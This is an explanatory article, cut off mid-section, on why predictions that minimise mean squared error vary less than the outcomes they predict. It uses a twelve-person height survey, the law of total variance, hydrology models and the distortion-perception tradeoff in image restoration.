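# How minimising squared error can remove the variability a prediction was meant to reproduce

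## Squared error as a stand-in for a good prediction

Mean squared error (MSE) is the most common score for predictions of numerical quantities. It is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values, so a lower score is better. Statisticians use it to fit regression lines, engineers use it to compare restored images with the originals, and machine-learning researchers use it to train and rank models. When the outcome is partly unpredictable, the predictions with the lowest possible MSE vary less, taken together, than the true values do.

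Suppose a survey has everyone's age and sex but only half of the heights. An analyst fits a model to the people with a recorded height and uses it to fill in the rest, choosing the model so that the MSE of the filled-in values is as low as possible. Statisticians call this imputation, and Stef van Buuren's *Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (2026) uses missing heights as an example. Each filled-in height is a reasonable guess about one person, but the completed survey has too few tall people and too few short people, because the model gives every forty-year-old man whose height is missing the average height of forty-year-old men. A hospital that used the completed survey to decide how many extra-long beds to buy would buy too few.

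### The same survey with twelve people

The effect is easy to reproduce by hand with a made-up survey of six women and six men. Three of the women reported heights of 156, 162 and 168 cm, and three of the men reported 170, 176 and 182 cm. The other six people left the question blank. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume their true heights are the same six numbers, so the people who answered perfectly represent those who did not.

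The marginal distribution of height is the distribution of all twelve true heights, men and women together. Its mean is 169 cm. Its variance is the average squared distance of the heights from that mean. The heights lie 13, 7 and 1 cm from 169 on either side, so the variance is (169 + 49 + 1)/3 = 73 square centimetres. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 8.5 cm, and is easier to interpret because it is in centimetres. Both measure spread, meaning how much the values vary.

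A conditional distribution is the set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, given what one already knows. If all one knows is that a person in this survey is a woman, her height is 156, 162 or 168 cm, each with probability one third. The average of a conditional distribution is the conditional mean, which is 162 cm for the women and 176 cm for the men.

When the analyst knows only each person's sex, the conditional means are also the guesses with the lowest MSE. The analyst fills in 162 cm for each missing woman and 176 cm for each missing man. In each group, one guess is exactly right and two are 6 cm off, so the MSE is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. Any other guess gives a higher MSE. Guessing 165 cm for the women, for instance, raises theirs to 33. The analyst then combines the six recorded heights with the six filled-in ones.

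| | True heights | Completed survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (cm) | 169 | 169 |
| Variance (cm²) | 73 | 61 |
| Standard deviation (cm) | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| People over 180 cm | 2 | 1 |
| People under 160 cm | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation of height with sex | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Correlation, in the last row, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. Sex is coded here as 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Among the six people whose heights were filled in, sex determines height exactly, so the correlation is 1, which raises the correlation for the whole survey from 0.82 to 0.90. A researcher who treated the filled-in heights as real measurements would conclude that sex accounts for more of the variation in height than it does.

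The mean is unchanged, but everything else in the table has changed. The distortion is larger in the filled-in half alone, where the variance is 49 instead of 73 and nobody is over 180 or under 160 cm. The shortfall of 24 equals the MSE, and not by coincidence. Van Buuren found the same pattern in simulated samples of a thousand cases, so it is not limited to tiny surveys.

### Why squared error became the default

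Squared error is widely used in large part because it is convenient, and people have known this from the start. Adrien-Marie Legendre, who published the method of least squares in 1805, recommended it because it strikes a balance among the errors and keeps the extreme ones from dominating. Pierre-Simon Laplace preferred to minimise the expected absolute error, but the calculations were hard to carry out in practice. The engineers Wang and Bovik (2009) report in *Mean Squared Error* that Carl Friedrich Gauss, who introduced MSE in its statistical form, noted that it was convenient but arbitrary as a measure of actual loss.

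Wang and Bovik, who work on image processing, give a fuller list of its advantages. The score has no settings to choose, and it takes one multiplication and two additions per data point. It corresponds to ordinary geometric distance if a set of values is treated as a single point in a space with many dimensions. When independent sources of error with zero mean act one after another, their MSEs add, so an engineer can study each source separately. The score is also convex, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped, and differentiable, meaning the graph has no corners. A training procedure can therefore follow the slope downhill, and in many problems, such as fitting a straight line, a formula gives the answer directly.

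The single guess that minimises the average squared error is the conditional mean. If the guess is *c* and the conditional mean is *m*, the average squared error is the variance of the conditional distribution plus (*c* − *m*)². In the example above, the guess of 165 for the women scored 24 + 3² = 33. The guess doesn't affect the variance, and the other term is zero only when *c* equals *m*. *Lossless Compression* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate models of time series, gets the same result with calculus. The slope of the average squared error is −2(*m* − *c*), which is zero only at the conditional mean.

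*Lossless Compression* also points out a drawback of that uniqueness. Minimising the squared error determines the conditional mean but nothing else about the conditional distribution. If the three women had measured 161, 162 and 163 cm, the best guess would have been 162 cm, just as it would have been if they had measured 142, 162 and 182 cm. The optimal prediction is the same for a population of women of nearly equal height as for one with the same mean that includes very short and very tall women.

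Other scores pick out other features of the distribution. The obvious alternative is the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025), a survey of training objectives, notes that it is less sensitive to outliers but has no derivative at zero, and that minimising it gives the median (the middle value) instead of the mean. For three incomes of 10, 20 and 90 thousand, the guess with the lowest squared error is 40 thousand and the guess with the lowest absolute error is 20 thousand. Switching scores does not restore the missing variety, because a single number still has to stand for all three people. *Metrics and scoring*, from the user guide of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that the outcome usually has a whole probability distribution and that a point prediction reports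 one chosen property of it, such as the mean, the median or a quantile.

Many people use squared error without choosing it. It is the default in scikit-learn's *GradientBoostingRegressor*, a standard tool for numerical prediction. Wang and Bovik observe that because researchers have always compared methods by MSE, a new method needs an MSE figure for comparison. They describe the prevailing attitudes as ranging from "it's easy to use and not so bad" to "everyone else uses it". *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) still justifies MSE as the measure of discrepancy by its interpretability and widespread use.

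### What people want from a low score

Sometimes a low squared error is what a person wants. If a tailor has to cut a jacket for one missing respondent, and loses more the further off the guess is, the tailor should use the conditional mean, and nothing in the twelve-person survey contradicts this.

Problems arise when people treat predictions as data. Researchers who fill in missing survey answers rarely care about any one respondent's height. They want to know how much heights vary, what share of people lie beyond some threshold, or how height relates to weight or social class. These depend on the whole collection of values, but MSE averages a separate error for each case and never compares one prediction with another. Wang and Bovik count this as a convenience, since a computer can evaluate each data point without storing the others. It also means that a model can predict the same height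 for every man whose height is missing and incur no penalty for the lack of variation.

Images with almost the same MSE can look very different. Wang and Bovik altered a photograph of Albert Einstein in several ways, including brightening it, adding noise, compressing it heavily and blurring it. Six of the altered versions had an MSE between 306 and 313 relative to the original. The brightened picture looks nearly untouched, while the noisy, compressed and blurred ones look plainly damaged. The structural similarity index is meant to follow human perception and gives identical pictures a score of 1. On this index, the six ranged from 0.987 for the brightened picture to 0.576 for one of the noisy ones. Wang and Bovik favour the index as an alternative to MSE, so its exact values deserve some caution, but anyone can see the differences between the pictures without it.

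A low MSE does not guarantee realistic variability, but people use the score as if it did. Van Buuren reports that machine-learning researchers widely regard minimal MSE as the gold standard for imputation. In the usual contest he describes, researchers delete some values from a dataset, let each method fill them in, and compare the results with the truth. The method with the lowest MSE wins, and other researchers then use it to complete files for analyses of spread and correlation, which depend on variability that MSE does not measure.

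### Proxy and target property

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of a target property, which is the thing they want it to track. In the survey, MSE is the proxy, and the target property is that the filled-in heights vary as much as real heights do. A proxy can have several target properties, and others here include closeness to the truth, tails and correlations. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general situation, in which a decision-maker has a goal but, through lack of knowledge, can act only on a metric.

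MSE is a more reasonable proxy for realistic spread than the table suggests. A model with an MSE of zero gets every value right, so it also gets the spread, the tails and the correlations right. Above zero, MSE and spread often improve together. An analyst who did not know anyone's sex would have to guess 169 cm for everybody, which gives an MSE of 73 and no spread. Knowing sex lowers the MSE to 24 and raises the variance of the guesses to 49. Adding the parents' heights would probably lower the MSE and raise the variance further. Someone who compares models that use different amounts of information will keep seeing a lower MSE alongside a more realistic spread, and will reasonably come to rely on the connection.

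Squared error fails as a stand-in for a good prediction when the information stays the same and only the guesses change. Suppose a second analyst, who also knows only sex, fills in each blank with a height picked at random from the recorded heights of that sex. Over many repetitions, these random draws have the same spread as the real heights, with the right share of people over 180 cm and under 160 cm. Their average MSE is higher than 24, because 24 is the lowest possible from sex alone. Anyone who ranks the two analysts by MSE will therefore choose the first analyst's file, which lacks the tall and short people.

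The best-known statement about proxies that fail comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money because it had moved in step with incomes. By 1975 that relationship had in many cases broken down, most of all for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any pattern observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" in an account reprinted in *Goodhart’s law* (2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, when discussing the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’*.

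The shorter version of Goodhart's remark is easier to remember and claims more. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* gives a counterexample: a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. The essay interprets the remark as a warning about targeting something that is only related to what one cares about. MSE is such a target when what one cares about is spread.

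Most familiar examples of Goodhart's law involve people who respond to the target. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply the law to statistical prediction in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They assume that the training data are clean and that the people whom the model will later score, such as applicants for credit, alter their own data to get a better result. In the twelve-person survey, by contrast, every recorded height is correct, the people who answered are representative, nobody knows or cares how the analyst will fill in the blanks, and the model has found exactly the right averages. Yet for these twelve people, the score can still keep improving while a property that people trusted it to track gets worse. Whether the same holds for any data, however good the model is, depends on where the lost variance goes.

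## Why predictions with the lowest squared error vary too little

In the twelve-person survey, filling in the missing heights with sex averages reduced their variance by 24 square centimetres, and the MSE of those averages was also 24. The two numbers are equal for any data, as long as the predictions are the conditional means.

### Splitting the variance

The true heights vary for two reasons: men are taller than women on average, and people of the same sex differ from one another. The averages for the two sexes, 162 and 176 cm, each lie 7 cm from the overall mean, which accounts for a variance of 49. The differences within each sex account for the other 24, and the total is 73. Statisticians call the general version of this sum the law of total variance:

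Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) + E[Var(*Y*|*X*)]

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is what the analyst knows about each case, and E stands for an average. The first term measures how much the conditional mean, E[*Y*|*X*], varies from case to case. The second term is the average over all cases of Var(*Y*|*X*), the variance among cases that share the same *X*.

The law holds because every outcome equals its conditional mean plus a leftover, and the leftovers average zero among cases with the same *X*. The leftovers are therefore uncorrelated with the conditional means, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add.

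The conditional mean is the prediction with the lowest MSE, so the variance of the best predictions equals the first term. It falls short of the outcome's variance by the second term. The second term is also the predictions' MSE, because each prediction's error is the difference between the outcome and its conditional mean. The missing variance is therefore the part of the outcome's variance that cannot be predicted from *X*.

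Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove in *Expectations vs. Realities* that when the second term is above zero, no deterministic predictor (one that always gives the same answer for the same *X*) can both minimise the MSE and reproduce the marginal distribution of the outcomes. The predictions that minimise the MSE have a lower variance than the outcomes, so the two distributions must differ. The paper also considers predictors that use randomness. Any random departure from the conditional mean raises the MSE, just as a wrong fixed guess does, so restoring the missing variance means accepting a higher MSE. The next section works out the size of the increase.

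Green and colleagues call the second term's share of the total variance the "conditional uncertainty gap". In the survey it is 24/73, or about a third.

### The same result from the correlation

One can reach the same conclusion without mentioning conditional means. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, start from an outcome on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions also have a mean of 0. Their standard deviation is *s*, and their correlation with the outcome is *r*. Expanding the squared difference leaves the average squared prediction, which is *s*², plus the average squared outcome, which is 1, minus twice the average product of the two, which is *sr*:

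MSE = *s*² + 1 − 2*sr* = (*s* − *r*)² + (1 − *r*²)

The term 1 − *r*² depends only on the correlation, and (*s* − *r*)² is lowest, at zero, when *s* equals *r*. So for a given positive correlation, the MSE is lowest when the predictions have *r* times the spread of the outcomes. If the outcome is partly unpredictable, *r* is below 1, so these predictions are under-dispersed, meaning they have less spread than the outcomes.

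With a correlation of 0.8, which would be respectable in many fields, the predictions with the lowest MSE have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a variance of 0.64. Their MSE is 0.64 + 1 − 1.28 = 0.36. Their variance and MSE add up to 1, the variance of the outcomes, just as 49 and 24 add up to 73.

The share of extreme values falls by a larger proportion than the standard deviation does. The table shows what share of predictions exceeds the thresholds that 10% and 1% of real outcomes exceed, assuming outcomes and predictions both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

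| Correlation | Standard deviation of predictions | Variance | MSE | Predictions above the true top-10% threshold | Predictions above the true top-1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5% | 0.0002% |

In a normal distribution, the top tenth of outcomes begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.8, the predictions have a smaller standard deviation, so the same threshold is 1.60 of their standard deviations above the mean, and only about 5.5% of them exceed it. The threshold for the top hundredth is 2.33 of the outcomes' standard deviations above the mean, but 2.91 of the predictions'. Someone who used the predictions to estimate how often such extremes occur would get about once in 550 cases instead of once in 100.

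The two derivations agree when both apply. The conditional means in the survey have a standard deviation of 7 cm, against 8.5 cm for the true heights, and the ratio of 0.82 equals the correlation between sex and true height. The algebra with *s* and *r* also applies to a mediocre model whose predictions are far from the conditional means, as long as training can adjust their overall scale. In weather forecasting, Subich and colleagues apply it separately to patterns of each size.

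Hydrologists Gupta, Kling and colleagues reported the result earlier, in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (2009). They studied the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the usual score for simulations of river flow. It is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the observed flows, so maximising it is the same as minimising MSE. They tuned a simple rainfall and runoff model to five years of daily data from each of 49 Austrian river basins. The relative spread of the simulated flows ended up close to their correlation with the observed flows, as the formula predicts, and came close to its ideal value in only one basin.

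Gupta and colleagues then retuned the model with a score that rewards correlation, spread and the right mean separately. In the basin of the Glan River, the correlation rose from 0.888 to 0.889, the spread rose from 0.912 to 1.002 times the observed value, and the average flow fell from 1.028 to 1.007 times the observed value. All three improved, yet the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency fell from 0.786 to 0.776. The same happened in two other basins. This follows from the formula because raising *s* from 0.91 to 1.00 moves it further from *r*, which is about 0.89.

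Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* that hydrologists still commonly train models on squared error, and that these models tend to underestimate flood peaks.

### Predictions that cannot come true

Besides having too little spread, the predictions with the lowest MSE may consist entirely of values that never occur. *Lossless Compression* gives a simple example. Each new value in a series is either *μ* − *a* or *μ* + *a*, with equal probability, whatever came before. The prediction with the lowest MSE is *μ* every time, and its MSE is *a*². The series never takes the value *μ*, and the predictions have no variance.

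*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) gives an example in which the available information is useful. A signal takes one of three values, −1, 0 or 1. An observer has to estimate the signal from a reading alone, which is the signal plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the three values are equally common and the reading is exactly 1. The signal was probably 1, but noise could also have pushed up a 0 or even a −1. Weighting each value by how likely it was to produce the reading gives probabilities of about 57% for 1, 35% for 0 and 8% for −1. The conditional mean is 0.57 − 0.08, or about 0.5, so the estimate with the lowest MSE lies about halfway between two possible values of the signal. Across all readings, a histogram of the estimates would show a smooth spread between −1 and 1 instead of the true signal's three spikes. The estimate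 is exactly 0 only when the reading is exactly 0, which has probability zero, and no reading gives an estimate of exactly −1 or 1.

Minimising squared error blurs pictures. Blau and Michaeli assembled images from 100 small pictures, mostly handwritten digits with some blanks, and added noise. They then computed the estimate with the lowest MSE, which is the average of all the pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probabilities. The average of a sharp 3 and a sharp 8 is a grey smudge with some features of both, which does not appear in the collection.

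### What the best predictions get right

Predictions that minimise the MSE still have the correct mean, because conditional means average out to the overall mean. This is why the completed survey still had a mean height of 169 cm. The predictions are also calibrated, meaning that the cases predicted at any value *v* have outcomes that average *v*. For example, everyone with a filled-in height of 176 cm is a man, and the men whose heights are missing average 176 cm.

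*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) calls this property auto-calibration and traces a common test of it to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969). An analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes as a function of the forecasts, then checks that the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero, as it does when the forecasts are the conditional means.

Calibration also explains why MSE and spread so often improve together. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) expresses the MSE as uncertainty minus information plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, information is the variance of the predictions after any correction needed to calibrate them, and miscalibration is the average squared size of that correction. In the survey, this gives 73 − 49 + 0 = 24. If predictions are already calibrated, the MSE is the variance of the outcomes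 minus the variance of the predictions. Of two calibrated models, the one with the lower MSE therefore has more spread, but it still has less spread than the outcomes unless its MSE is zero.

Predictions of a partly unpredictable outcome therefore cannot be calibrated and also vary as much as the outcome does. Random draws have the right spread, but they are not calibrated, because the men assigned a height of 182 cm still average 176 cm.

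Even when each prediction equals the average outcome of the cases that receive it, predictions can be wrong on average for cases with a given outcome. Lee and Chen (2026) show this for ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*. Among cases with the same true outcome, the average prediction is only *r*² times as far from the overall mean as the outcome is. At a correlation of 0.8, cases whose true value is 2 standard deviations above the mean have predictions that average only 1.28 standard deviations above it. Predictions are therefore too low on average for high outcomes and too high for low ones.

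Which regression slope matters depends on how the model is used. For the Pitten River in Austria, Gupta and colleagues found a slope of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, when they regressed observed flows on simulated ones, but 0.77 when they regressed simulated flows on observed ones. A forecaster issuing routine daily forecasts would care about the first slope, while an engineer asking whether the model would have produced a flood that did occur would care about the second.

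The product of the two slopes is always *r*², so both can equal 1 only if the correlation is perfect. Lee and Chen propose a form of regression that forces the slope against the true outcome to be 1. Predictions with a correlation of 0.8 would then need a standard deviation 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that of the outcomes.

The shrinkage also affects later analyses. For example, researchers predict people's ages from brain scans and then study how the predicted ages relate to other measurements. Lee and Chen show that if such a measurement is related to the predictions only through the true outcome, the estimated effect on the outcome is *r*² times its real size, so a correlation of 0.8 would cut the estimate by 36%. In the survey, however, the link between height and sex came out too strong because the analyst had used sex to make the predictions.

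### Why more data does not help

Overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a particular sample, usually increases the spread of predictions. Suppose the analyst in the survey has the heights of only one randomly chosen woman and one randomly chosen man, and uses them to fill in every blank. The gap between the two heights is sometimes too large and sometimes too small, and the large gaps raise the variance of the filled-in heights to 61 on average. The MSE averages 48. With ten recorded heights for each sex, the MSE falls to 26.4 and the variance to 50.2. With unlimited data, they fall to 24 and 49. The true variance is 73, so the variance of the filled-in heights gets further from the true value as the estimates improve.

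Although these predictions vary too little, their mean is exactly right, so they aren't biased in the everyday sense of being too high or too low overall. A more powerful model wouldn't restore the missing variation, because the conditional mean already has the lowest expected squared error that any model could achieve from the same information.

Green and colleagues tested the case of a perfect model. They simulated a system with delayed feedback and random disturbances, running 1,000 possible futures from each starting point to closely approximate the true conditional distribution without training a model. Forecasting the average of these futures gave a low MSE but too little spread, while forecasting one future chosen at random gave a higher MSE but a realistic distribution.

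In the same system, the problem grows with uncertainty. In one set of simulations, the unpredictable share of the variance was 0.05 when forecasting 20 steps ahead, 0.57 at 100 steps and 0.87 at 200 steps. By the law of total variance, the forecasts with the lowest possible MSE have about 97%, 66% and 36% of the true standard deviation at those distances. At 20 steps, the forecasting methods that Green and colleagues compared gave similar results, and those with a low MSE also had a realistic distribution. At 200 steps, the results differed more between methods, and the forecasts with the lowest MSE clearly varied too little.

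Noise in the inputs is another common cause of flattened predictions, and *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) warns that people sometimes mistake it for a shortage of extreme training examples. Measurement error spreads out the inputs without changing the outcomes, so a line fitted to them is shallower than the true relationship. If the error has as much variance as the quantity being measured, the fitted slope is half the true one. The paper treats this as a bias, which it is for a scientist who wants to know the true relationship, but the shallow line is the best one for predicting from equally noisy readings. More training data from the same instrument would leave the line shallow, but a more precise instrument would make more of the outcome predictable and restore some of the spread.

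The effect disappears only when the information the analyst has determines the outcome. If the survey had also recorded everyone's height in inches, the analyst could convert it to centimetres, and the filled-in values would have an MSE of zero and exactly the right variance. Even if genes, diet and illness entirely determine a person's height, predictions based only on sex will still vary too little.

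### Absolute error and other alternatives

Predictions that minimise mean absolute error also vary too little. They are medians instead of means. For symmetric distributions, such as heights within each sex in the survey, the median equals the mean, so the predictions are the same. Predictions for lopsided distributions can vary even less.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster with no other information has to predict each day's value, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it is dry. If the forecast is *g*, between 0 and 1, the expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − *g*) + 0.7*g*, or 0.3 + 0.4*g*. This is lowest when *g* is 0, so the best forecast is that it will never rain. Knowing more about each day might not help. If the chance of rain were 20% on some days and 45% on others, the best forecast would still be dry every day. In the original case, minimising squared error would give a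 forecast of 0.3 every day. No day has that value and the forecasts still have no spread, but they keep the mean, which absolute error loses, and so imply the right number of rainy days in a year.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared several forecasters. The "statistician" knew how the data arose and always forecast the true conditional mean, while the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist's unvarying forecasts had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The statistician could have reduced its absolute error to 0.86 by forecasting the conditional median. In this simulation the median is always 0.455 times the conditional mean, so the forecasts with the lowest absolute error would have had less than half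 the spread of those with the lowest squared error, and less than half the correct average.

Another option is to predict the single most likely value, which is always a value that can occur. Blau and Michaeli tried this on their three-valued signal. If −1 and 1 each have probability 0.4 and 0 has probability 0.2, the most likely value is −1 after any negative reading and 1 after any positive one. The estimates are therefore never 0, although a fifth of the true signals are. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the same rule produced more and more blank images as the noise increased. The blank image was 5,400 times as common in the collection as any particular digit image, so it became the most likely image when the noise hid the details.

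Blau and Michaeli also prove a result about every score that compares estimates with originals one case at a time. When noise or blurring has left several originals possible and there is a single best way of estimating, the estimates may have the right distribution for one particular kind of data, but an arbitrarily small change in the data can spoil the match. For example, if 0 never occurs in the three-valued signal, choosing the most likely value gives −1 half the time and 1 half the time, which is exactly right. If 0 occurs once in a thousand cases, the rule still never predicts it, so the distributions no longer match. Scores for whole predicted distributions, which a later section covers, apply to a different kind of prediction.

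## What it costs in squared error to restore the spread

Restoring the missing variance raises the MSE by an amount that depends on the method. Replacing each prediction with a random draw from the conditional distribution exactly doubles the MSE, but another method can often restore the variance with a smaller increase.

### Why a random draw doubles the error

In the twelve-person survey, one analyst filled in each missing height with the average for that person's sex, and another used a recorded height of the same sex, picked at random. If a woman's height is missing, her true height and the randomly picked one both deviate from the average of 162 cm with a variance of 24. The two deviations are unrelated, so the variance of the difference between them is 24 + 24 = 48, which is the second analyst's MSE. The first analyst's MSE is 24, because only the woman's true height deviates from the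 average.

The argument works for any data. Given what is known about a case, the outcome and the random draw are independent and have the same distribution. If that distribution has variance *σ*², the average squared difference between them is 2*σ*². The lowest possible MSE is the average of *σ*² over all cases, so the random draw has twice the lowest possible MSE. Blau and Michaeli prove the result for images, where the outcome is a list of pixel values and the squared differences are summed over the pixels.

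The root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, is in the original units and rises less than the MSE does, by a factor of √2, or about 41%. In the survey it rises from 4.9 to 6.9 cm.

### Accuracy and realism in restored images

This trade-off appears in image restoration, where a program estimates an original picture from a noisy, blurred or shrunken copy. The estimate with the lowest MSE is blurred, as it was for the handwritten digits, and lacks fine textures such as hair and grass. Programs that produced sharp, convincing pictures often had a higher MSE. Researchers usually attributed this to a flaw in MSE and looked for a measure closer to human perception.

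Blau and Michaeli give a different explanation, which separates two properties of a restoration method. Distortion is the average difference between each restored image and its own original, by any chosen measure. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored images resemble real images as a collection, regardless of which original each one came from. They define it by how well an observer can tell whether an image is real or restored, when each is equally likely to be shown. If the two kinds of image have the same distribution, even the best possible observer is right only half the time. Perfect perceptual quality therefore means that the marginal distributions match, here for whole images instead of heights.

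Their general result is that as the permitted distortion falls, the best perceptual quality any method could reach either stays the same or gets worse. This holds for every measure of distortion, including those designed to follow human vision, because a looser limit on distortion allows every method that a tighter limit allows, and possibly better ones. This argument alone does not show that quality ever has to get worse. In general it does, because, as the previous section described, the method with the lowest distortion cannot reliably have the right distribution.

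Blau and Michaeli also prove that the curve is convex for most common measures of the difference between distributions. This is because choosing between two methods by tossing a coin gives a distortion halfway between theirs and a distribution at least as realistic as their average. As a result, when a method is already very accurate or very realistic, a small further gain in that quality requires a large loss in the other.

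They traced such a curve with the noisy handwritten digits, using a generative adversarial network. In this setup, one network restores images while another learns to tell restored images from real ones, and training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. They added this penalty to the MSE with an adjustable weight and trained a separate denoiser for each weight. The restored digits were blurred at low weights and became sharper but less accurate as the weight increased. One denoiser had the same MSE as the rule that picks the single most likely image, but its digits were far more realistic. Its digits were also nearly as realistic as real digits chosen without using the noisy image, and much closer to the originals.

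Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 published methods for super-resolution, which enlarges a small image and fills in missing detail. They used each method to enlarge 100 photographs by a factor of four. They measured distortion in six ways and realism with NIQE, a score that compares an image's statistics with those of natural photographs and doesn't require the original image. On all six distortion measures, no method combined very low distortion with high realism. Among the methods closest to that combination, the more realistic ones had higher distortion. Among methods further from it, realism and distortion could improve together.

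The most realistic methods had nearly √2 times the RMSE of the most accurate ones, or nearly double the MSE. Blau and Michaeli point out that a random draw increases the error by this factor. The agreement is suggestive, but these methods were not true random draws, and a later analysis found that some of them had more error than necessary.

### The lowest price for a given degree of realism

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact tradeoff curve for squared error. They measure the difference between two distributions with the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two collections with the same number of values, this distance is the square root of the smallest average squared gap that can be achieved by pairing their values one-to-one.

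In the survey, the analyst who used averages filled in 162 cm three times and 176 cm three times. The true heights were 156, 162, 168, 170, 176 and 182 cm. The best pairing matches the two lists from shortest to tallest, which gives squared gaps of 36, 0, 36, 36, 0 and 36. Their average is 24, so the distance is √24, or about 4.9 cm. Two identical collections have a distance of zero, whatever order their values are in. For pictures, each image is a single point with one coordinate per pixel.

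Let *D*\* be the lowest possible MSE, and let *P*\* be the Wasserstein-2 distance between the true distribution and the distribution of the conditional means. If someone insists that the estimates lie within a distance *P* of the true distribution, the lowest MSE they can have is

*D*(*P*) = *D*\* + (*P*\* − *P*)², for *P* between 0 and *P*\*

If the tolerated distance is greater than *P*\*, the conditional means already qualify and the lowest MSE is *D*\*. The formula holds for any distribution and any kind of degradation, so *D*\* and *P*\* determine the whole curve. In the survey, the formula gives 24 + (4.9 − *P*)². A full match (*P* = 0) therefore has an MSE of at least 24 + 24 = 48, so no method that knows only sex can reproduce the distribution of heights with a lower MSE than a random draw.

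The proof first splits the MSE of any estimate based only on the known information into *D*\* and the average squared gap between the estimate and the conditional mean. As in the law of total variance, these two parts add because the conditional mean's errors are uncorrelated with anything computed from that information.

The gap compares each estimate with the conditional mean for the same case, which is one way to pair estimates with conditional means. The Wasserstein-2 distance uses the pairing with the smallest average squared gap, so the average squared gap here is at least the square of that distance. The distance from the conditional means to the true distribution is *P*\*. By the triangle inequality, estimates within *P* of the true distribution must therefore be at least *P*\* − *P* from the conditional means, and their MSE is at least *D*\* + (*P*\* − *P*)². The curve is quadratic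 because moving the estimates away from the conditional means adds the square of the distance moved to the MSE.

One can reach this minimum by averaging two estimators for each case: the conditional mean, with weight *P*/*P*\*, and the full match with the lowest MSE, with the remaining weight. The average lies on the straight line between them, at a distance of *P* from the full match and *P*\* − *P* from the conditional mean. Because these distances add up to *P*\*, the distance between the two estimators, the average has the lowest possible MSE for that degree of realism. Changing the weight produces every other optimal compromise.

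The analyst in the survey could, for instance, move each random draw halfway back to the average for that sex. A missing woman would then be assigned a height of 159, 162 or 165 cm. This halves the distance to the true distribution, from 4.9 to 2.45 cm, and gives an MSE of 24 + 6 = 30. Compared with using the full random draws, it achieves half of the improvement in realism and adds only a quarter as much error.

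The formula also explains why a full match never needs more than twice the minimum squared error. Pairing each outcome with its own conditional mean gives an average squared gap of *D*\*, and the best pairing is at least as good, so *P*\*² is at most *D*\*. A random draw always has twice the minimum error. In the survey, no full match has a smaller error, because every woman is shorter than every man, so re-pairing the heights cannot reduce the gaps. Freirich and colleagues argue that images are usually different. Under a common assumption about image statistics, they show that a random draw has the smallest error of any full match if the degraded picture determines some components of the image exactly and gives no information about the others. Most degraded pictures give partial information about many components, so a full match with a smaller error exists.

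The match that adds the least squared error may not need any randomness. If the conditional means vary continuously, a fixed transformation of them is enough. But the survey has only two conditional means, and a fixed transformation can't turn two values into six.

Freirich and colleagues tried mixing on real photographs with 12 super-resolution methods. They took EDSR, the most accurate, and ESRGAN, which was trained for realism, and averaged their outputs pixel by pixel. They compared the mixtures with two versions of SRGAN, also trained for realism. In the table, a lower distance means more realistic images.

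| Method | RMSE | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| SRGAN, one version | 18.09 | 5.03 |
| 12% EDSR, 88% ESRGAN | 18.15 | 2.48 |
| SRGAN, another version | 16.94 | 5.88 |
| 30% EDSR, 70% ESRGAN | 16.82 | 4.15 |

A simple average of the outputs of two existing programs halved the distance at almost the same RMSE in one comparison and reduced both in the other. The distance reflects only the means and covariances of 9×9-pixel patches, so it can miss other flaws. Still, the result shows that these versions of SRGAN were not on the optimal curve.

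### Three perfect matches with very different errors

In the previous section's example with a correlation of 0.8, the outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 and an MSE of 0.36. Suppose everything is normally distributed and the known information is a single measurement for each case.

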